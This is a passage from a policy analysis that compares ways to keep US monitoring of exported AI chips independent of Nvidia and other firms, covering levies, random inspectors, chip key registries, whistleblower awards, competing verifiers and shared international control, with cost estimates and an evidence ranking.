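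A 0.1% levy on a $40,000 chip is $40. While chips are scarce, Nvidia probably charges close to what buyers will pay, so its shareholders would bear most of the levy. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia could pass more of it on to cloud companies and, through them, to their customers. Taxpayers would also bear a share if Nvidia could deduct the levy from its taxable profit. At the US corporate rate of 21%, every $100 of the levy that Nvidia absorbed would cut its tax bill by $21.

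The levy would need an Act of Congress because BIS has no power to impose a charge on sales, even though the existing ban on licence fees may not cover one. Federal law also requires agencies to hand money they receive to the Treasury, so BIS would need an exemption to keep the proceeds. Congress grants such exemptions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), would let another Commerce Department agency keep $12 million in fees.

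The constitutional ban on export taxes is a harder obstacle. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a 0.125% charge on the value of exported cargo because it did not depend on the port services the exporter used. A levy on the value of exported chips would closely resemble that charge. Congress could instead charge companies for the actual cost of monitoring, or set each company's share of the cost by its market value, as the PCAOB does with listed companies.

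A levy would protect BIS from lobbying over its annual budget, but chip companies do not seem to be lobbying to cut that budget. One of their trade associations has asked Congress to give BIS more money. A House bill would grant the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*, and the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million.

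A levy would also not affect the industry's political ties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, President Trump lobbied the board directly, and the board reinstated Huang 11 days later. An official who worried about offending a friend of the president would worry just as much if a levy paid their salary.

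Commerce Secretary Lutnick has suggested that fines could cover the cost of enforcement. He told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), and Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* quotes him as saying that agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost. BIS wants about $152 million for 290 agents and their support staff, so even the low end of that range implies

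3 × $152 million = $456 million

a year in extra fines. BIS penalties came to $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, and a single settlement with the toolmaker Applied Materials was worth $252 million. Income that varies so much is a poor basis for a payroll. An agency that lived on fines would also have reason to pursue rich American companies ahead of small foreign smugglers, and it would lose money if smugglers gave up.

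### Inspectors whom the company cannot choose

To stop data centre operators from choosing lenient auditors, BIS could approve a list of audit firms and assign one to each site by lottery. A central fund would pay the auditor a fixed fee, and the operator could object only to a real conflict of interest. The Gujarat experiment supports this design, but it tested several measures together, so it doesn't show whether any one of them would work alone.

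BIS would also send a second team to some of the same sites. Operators should have to register every serial number and report each transfer before it happens, so that the second team could check any missing chips against the reported transfers. BIS would need to keep the list of rechecks secret, which the PCAOB failed to do. BIS could choose the sites at random on the day the team leaves.

The inspections would be cheap compared with the chips. If a visit cost $30,000 and BIS covered 400 foreign data centres once a year, with repeat visits to 20% of them, the total would be

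(400 + 80) × $30,000 = $14.4 million,

or about 4% of what the levy would raise. Finding the people would be harder. In mid-2025 a single BIS officer handled inspections and investigations for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*. BIS has since asked to increase its officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, but they must check every other kind of controlled export as well.

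A lottery would do little for audits of Nvidia itself, so a permanent government team would suit that job better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at each plant so that they do not grow too close to the staff.

### Data, keys and logs outside the seller's control

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could send a copy of its readings directly to a BIS server. BIS would then learn that a machine had gone offline as soon as Nvidia did, and could set its own threshold for a suspicious delay. Unlike a levy or a lottery, this would remove much of the vendor's power to withhold or soften results. The evidence for this design is the Megaspeed case, in which BIS relied on Nvidia's incomplete count. No experiment has tested the design.

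If a million chips each sent one kilobyte of data a day, BIS would receive only one gigabyte a day. The main expense would be analysts to follow up on the alarms.

Congress can also publish data that the government holds. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of licence data on Nvidia and AMD. If Nvidia alone had held those records, the committee would have had to request or subpoena them. The release may give companies a reason to share as little as possible with BIS, so the law should specify which data a committee may publish.

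Even with raw data, BIS would still rely on Nvidia to confirm each chip's identity. An independent registry could remove that reliance by recording every chip's public key at the factory. BIS could then use the key to verify the chip's signatures without asking Nvidia, but no one could use it to forge them. Nvidia also could not quietly add chips to the record later. The matching private key would stay inside the chip, and Nvidia would still sign its own security updates. The registry would also need its own copy of the firmware's reference values, because a valid signature does not show that the software is unaltered.

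The same body could keep the logs. Each entry would include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who had saved the latest fingerprint could detect a later deletion or change. Web browsers already use public logs of this kind to police the companies that certify websites. In 2015 Google used these logs to discover that Symantec, then a large certifier, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Outsiders can catch a careless certifier this way, at least when the website's owner wants the check to work. The log would not show whether an entry was false from the start, so someone would still have to visit the building.

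A registry of several million chips would be far smaller than the web's certificate logs, which hold billions of certificates. Protecting the registry from hackers would account for most of its cost.

### Power over standards and limits on job moves

Industry bodies could still draft the technical standard for chip monitoring if Commerce had to review it by a fixed date and could replace any part of it. The 1994 wiretap law gave the FCC a similar power, but the FCC waited for complaints and then had to justify each change. For chips, Congress could require the drafters to publish their test results and explain what they left out. Commerce might also find its changes easier to defend than the FCC did, because export control law shields most of its decisions from court review.

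Commerce can use this power only if it has its own engineers and a test laboratory. BIS asked for 38 specialised engineers for 2027, but *More Guards, No Guides* describes them as expert witnesses for criminal cases. They may have little time to test location checks.

Chip companies would want to hire engineers with that experience. US law already stops former officials from lobbying the government on particular cases they handled, but it mostly leaves them free to take the job. A stricter rule could make an engineer who worked on Nvidia's compliance wait two years before joining the company.

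Research is divided on whether officials go easy on companies that might later hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had, on the whole, been tougher enforcers, perhaps because a strong record made them more employable. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. A waiting period before officials could join the industry would make it harder to recruit chip engineers, who can earn far more there. It would deter fewer recruits if it covered only the companies an official had dealt with.

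### Rewards for people who report smuggling

A technician in a Malaysian data centre may know that chips are leaving before any signal fails. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such workers to come forward. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, a month after a House committee approved its own version, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Act was not among the three chip bills Eastland listed in the defence package.

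Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, people, including foreigners, whose information led to a fine could receive 10–30% of the money collected. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open an investigation. An employer who fired a whistleblower could have to reinstate them and pay twice the lost wages. On a fine the size of the Applied Materials settlement, the award would be between $25.2 million and $75.6 million. Awards would be much smaller in most years, since Grunewald puts the median yearly total of export penalties since 1996 at $13 million.

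Awards would weaken information capture by giving BIS sources inside the companies it depends on for facts. However, the bill generally denies awards to people who learned of a violation while working for an organisation that does the violator's compliance checks or internal audits. An employee of a chip auditor who saw a colleague make up a chip count would probably fall into that group.

The bill makes an exception if the employee reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to prevent "significant financial harm" or that the company was obstructing an investigation. Otherwise the employee must report internally and wait 120 days. An exception for financial harm makes sense in a scheme modelled on securities law, but the main harm from chip smuggling is to national security, and smugglers could move the chips long before the 120 days were up. Congress could fix this by adding harm to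 national security to the exception.

The SEC's programme, the model for the bill, had paid more than $2.2 billion in awards by mid-2025. Its awards are also 10–30% of penalties, so Grunewald infers that whistleblowers helped the SEC impose between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. IAPS's *Issue Brief* gives a figure of over $6 billion for the past decade. Grunewald works for IAPS, which favours the bill, and the SEC might have uncovered some of the cases without whistleblowers' help. He acknowledges that researchers have not studied the programme's effect on lawbreaking enough, but he cites work suggesting that it reduced accounting fraud and deterred insider trading.

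Grunewald also expected existing penalties to finance the start of the programme. Under the Senate's text, however, the fund would receive only fines from cases that depended on a whistleblower, so BIS would have to cover the early costs from its ordinary budget. Later, the fund's income would be available without further approval from Congress, but most of what remained at the end of each year would go to the Treasury.

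Whistleblowers receive an award only if a fine is collected, and fines are hard to collect from a small reseller in Singapore or Malaysia. A promise of reinstatement also does little for a worker whose employer has no presence in the United States.

The bill offers weak protection against a captured Commerce Department, which would judge the reports, run the investigations and decide whether to pay whistleblowers. Congress could also let whistleblowers sue violators themselves and keep part of the penalty, so that a case could reach a judge even if Commerce ignored it. Such lawsuits produced about 90% of the $2.2 billion that the government recovered under the False Claims Act in 2022, but a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024 and the government appealed. The Justice Department also runs a pilot programme that takes reports of export violations, according to *Reporting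 Technology Import/Export Violations*, a National Law Review article by a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

### Whether competition would make verifiers strict

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and check whether each private regulator achieves it. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards leave value judgements to people voters cannot remove. They expect competition to produce better monitoring technology. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such regulators might supervise.

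Ball's scheme is looser than Hadfield and Clark's because it is voluntary. A developer that found every certifier too strict could leave, though it would lose its protection from lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark would not let companies opt out, but a company could still switch to a more lenient regulator unless the government prevented it.

For chips, the outcome would depend on how well the government could detect a lenient verifier. Take a verifier with 20 clients that earns a profit of $200,000 a year from each. By overlooking problems it could attract five more clients and earn an extra $1 million. If the government caught it and withdrew its licence, it would lose, say, five years of profit from its original clients:

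5 × 20 × $200,000 = $20 million.

If a verifier would gain $1 million from leniency and lose $20 million if caught, leniency is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below 5%. A new verifier with only two clients has $2 million to lose, so the same leniency is profitable unless that chance is above 50%. Competition that brings in many newcomers would therefore make the problem worse. This fits the finding that new garages in New York seemed to use lenient emissions tests to win customers.

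The regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose work best when governments can observe the results. Officials cannot count undiscovered smuggled chips the way they can count self-driving car crashes. A verifier with no reported diversions might be doing its job well or might not be looking for any. Hadfield and Clark do not expect regulatory markets to suit every case, and chip monitoring seems to be one of the harder ones.

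If data centres chose their verifiers, competition would probably make chip monitoring more lenient. It could make monitoring stricter if the verifiers competed for work from BIS instead. BIS could hide known errors in a trial set of records, give the most sites to the companies that found the most errors, and decide by lottery which sites each company gets. This system would cost more than relying on one verifier, because BIS would have to pay for the trials and several companies would have to build similar tools.

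### Control shared between states

A company would find it harder to win over five governments than one. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and Malaysia, for example, could jointly hold the logs and send mixed teams of inspectors. Malaysian inspectors could enter a site in Malaysia more easily than Americans could, and American inspectors would notice if the Malaysian government protected a large investor.

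Brazil and Argentina have used a similar system for nuclear material since the early 1990s. Their shared agency sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. This shows that rivals can inspect each other's sensitive facilities, but it is weak evidence about capture by private companies, because both nuclear industries were largely state-controlled.

Shared control is slow to set up, and one member may be able to block a decision. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 states coordinate export controls, works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a decision. A chip agency could avoid such vetoes by letting a majority of members order an inspection, but it would still be expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, though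 that also covers other work.

### The price of independence

Independent inspectors may not understand what they are inspecting. The nuclear industry's institute solves this by borrowing engineers from other power companies, but an AMD engineer could not examine Nvidia's firmware without learning a competitor's secrets. University laboratories under contract to BIS are a better source of expertise. They would still need Nvidia to explain its designs, so the government should pay for tests that can prove those explanations wrong.

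Companies are right that more copies of the data mean more leaks. Assume that any one holder has a 5% chance of a serious breach over ten years, and that breaches are independent. With three holders who each keep a full copy, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

The holders could instead store the data in encrypted form and split the key so that any two of them must cooperate to read it. A thief would then have to breach at least two holders, and the chance of that is

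3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Splitting the key among several holders is therefore safer than trusting one, provided that they do not all run the same faulty software. In 2024, hackers linked to China showed the danger when they broke into US telephone networks and reportedly reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

Strict separation could also take years to arrange, while Nvidia's tool exists now. Commerce could accept the tool's reports for two years and let that approval lapse unless an independent laboratory had tested the tool by then. Nvidia would have a reason to help with the test instead of delaying it. The company could still lobby for an extension, so the law should require Commerce to publish its reasons for granting one.

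None of this protects the public from the government itself. Officials who know where every chip is and who uses it could spy on foreign competitors, reward friendly companies with quick approvals or threaten an ally's data centres during a trade dispute. Huang's reinstatement shows that presidents can put pressure on companies, just as companies can on presidents. Ball prefers private bodies partly because he thinks a central government regulator is a poor choice politically as well as practically.

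The law could reduce the risk of abuse by limiting the data to chip identities, locations and signal failures. Officials would need a court order to learn a customer's name or see what a chip was computing, and the tamper-evident log would record every search they made. Court orders take time, and smugglers can move a server within days, so BIS should be able to order an operator to keep the chips where they are in the meantime. If several states held the log, a government would also find it harder to hide misuse of the data.

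### Ranking the designs by evidence

The table ranks the designs by strength of evidence, strongest first. Repeat inspections rank slightly above random assignment because both the PCAOB studies and the Gujarat study support them. The levy ranks low because nobody has tested its effect on capture, though it would raise plenty of money.

| Design | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat inspections by a second team | Gujarat experiment; studies of PCAOB inspections | Chips can move between visits |
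| 2. Random assignment of inspectors | Gujarat experiment | Tested only as part of a package; unsuitable for auditing Nvidia |
| 3. Awards for whistleblowers | The SEC's record and some research on its effects | Many smugglers are beyond the reach of US fines |
| 4. Limits on job moves | Studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers | The studies point in different directions |
| 5. Public power to overrule a standard | The wiretap law of 1994 | One case, with long delays |
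| 6. Keys and logs held outside the company | Public logs of website certificates | Untested against an owner who wants to cheat |
| 7. Direct government access to raw data | The Megaspeed miscount | An inference from one case |
| 8. Levy with a protected budget | The PCAOB, which a levy funds | No study separates the levy from other features |
| 9. Control shared between states | Nuclear inspections in Brazil and Argentina | Says little about influence by private companies |
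| 10. Competing verifiers chosen by the client | Mixed results for bond ratings | Evidence from car inspections points to leniency |
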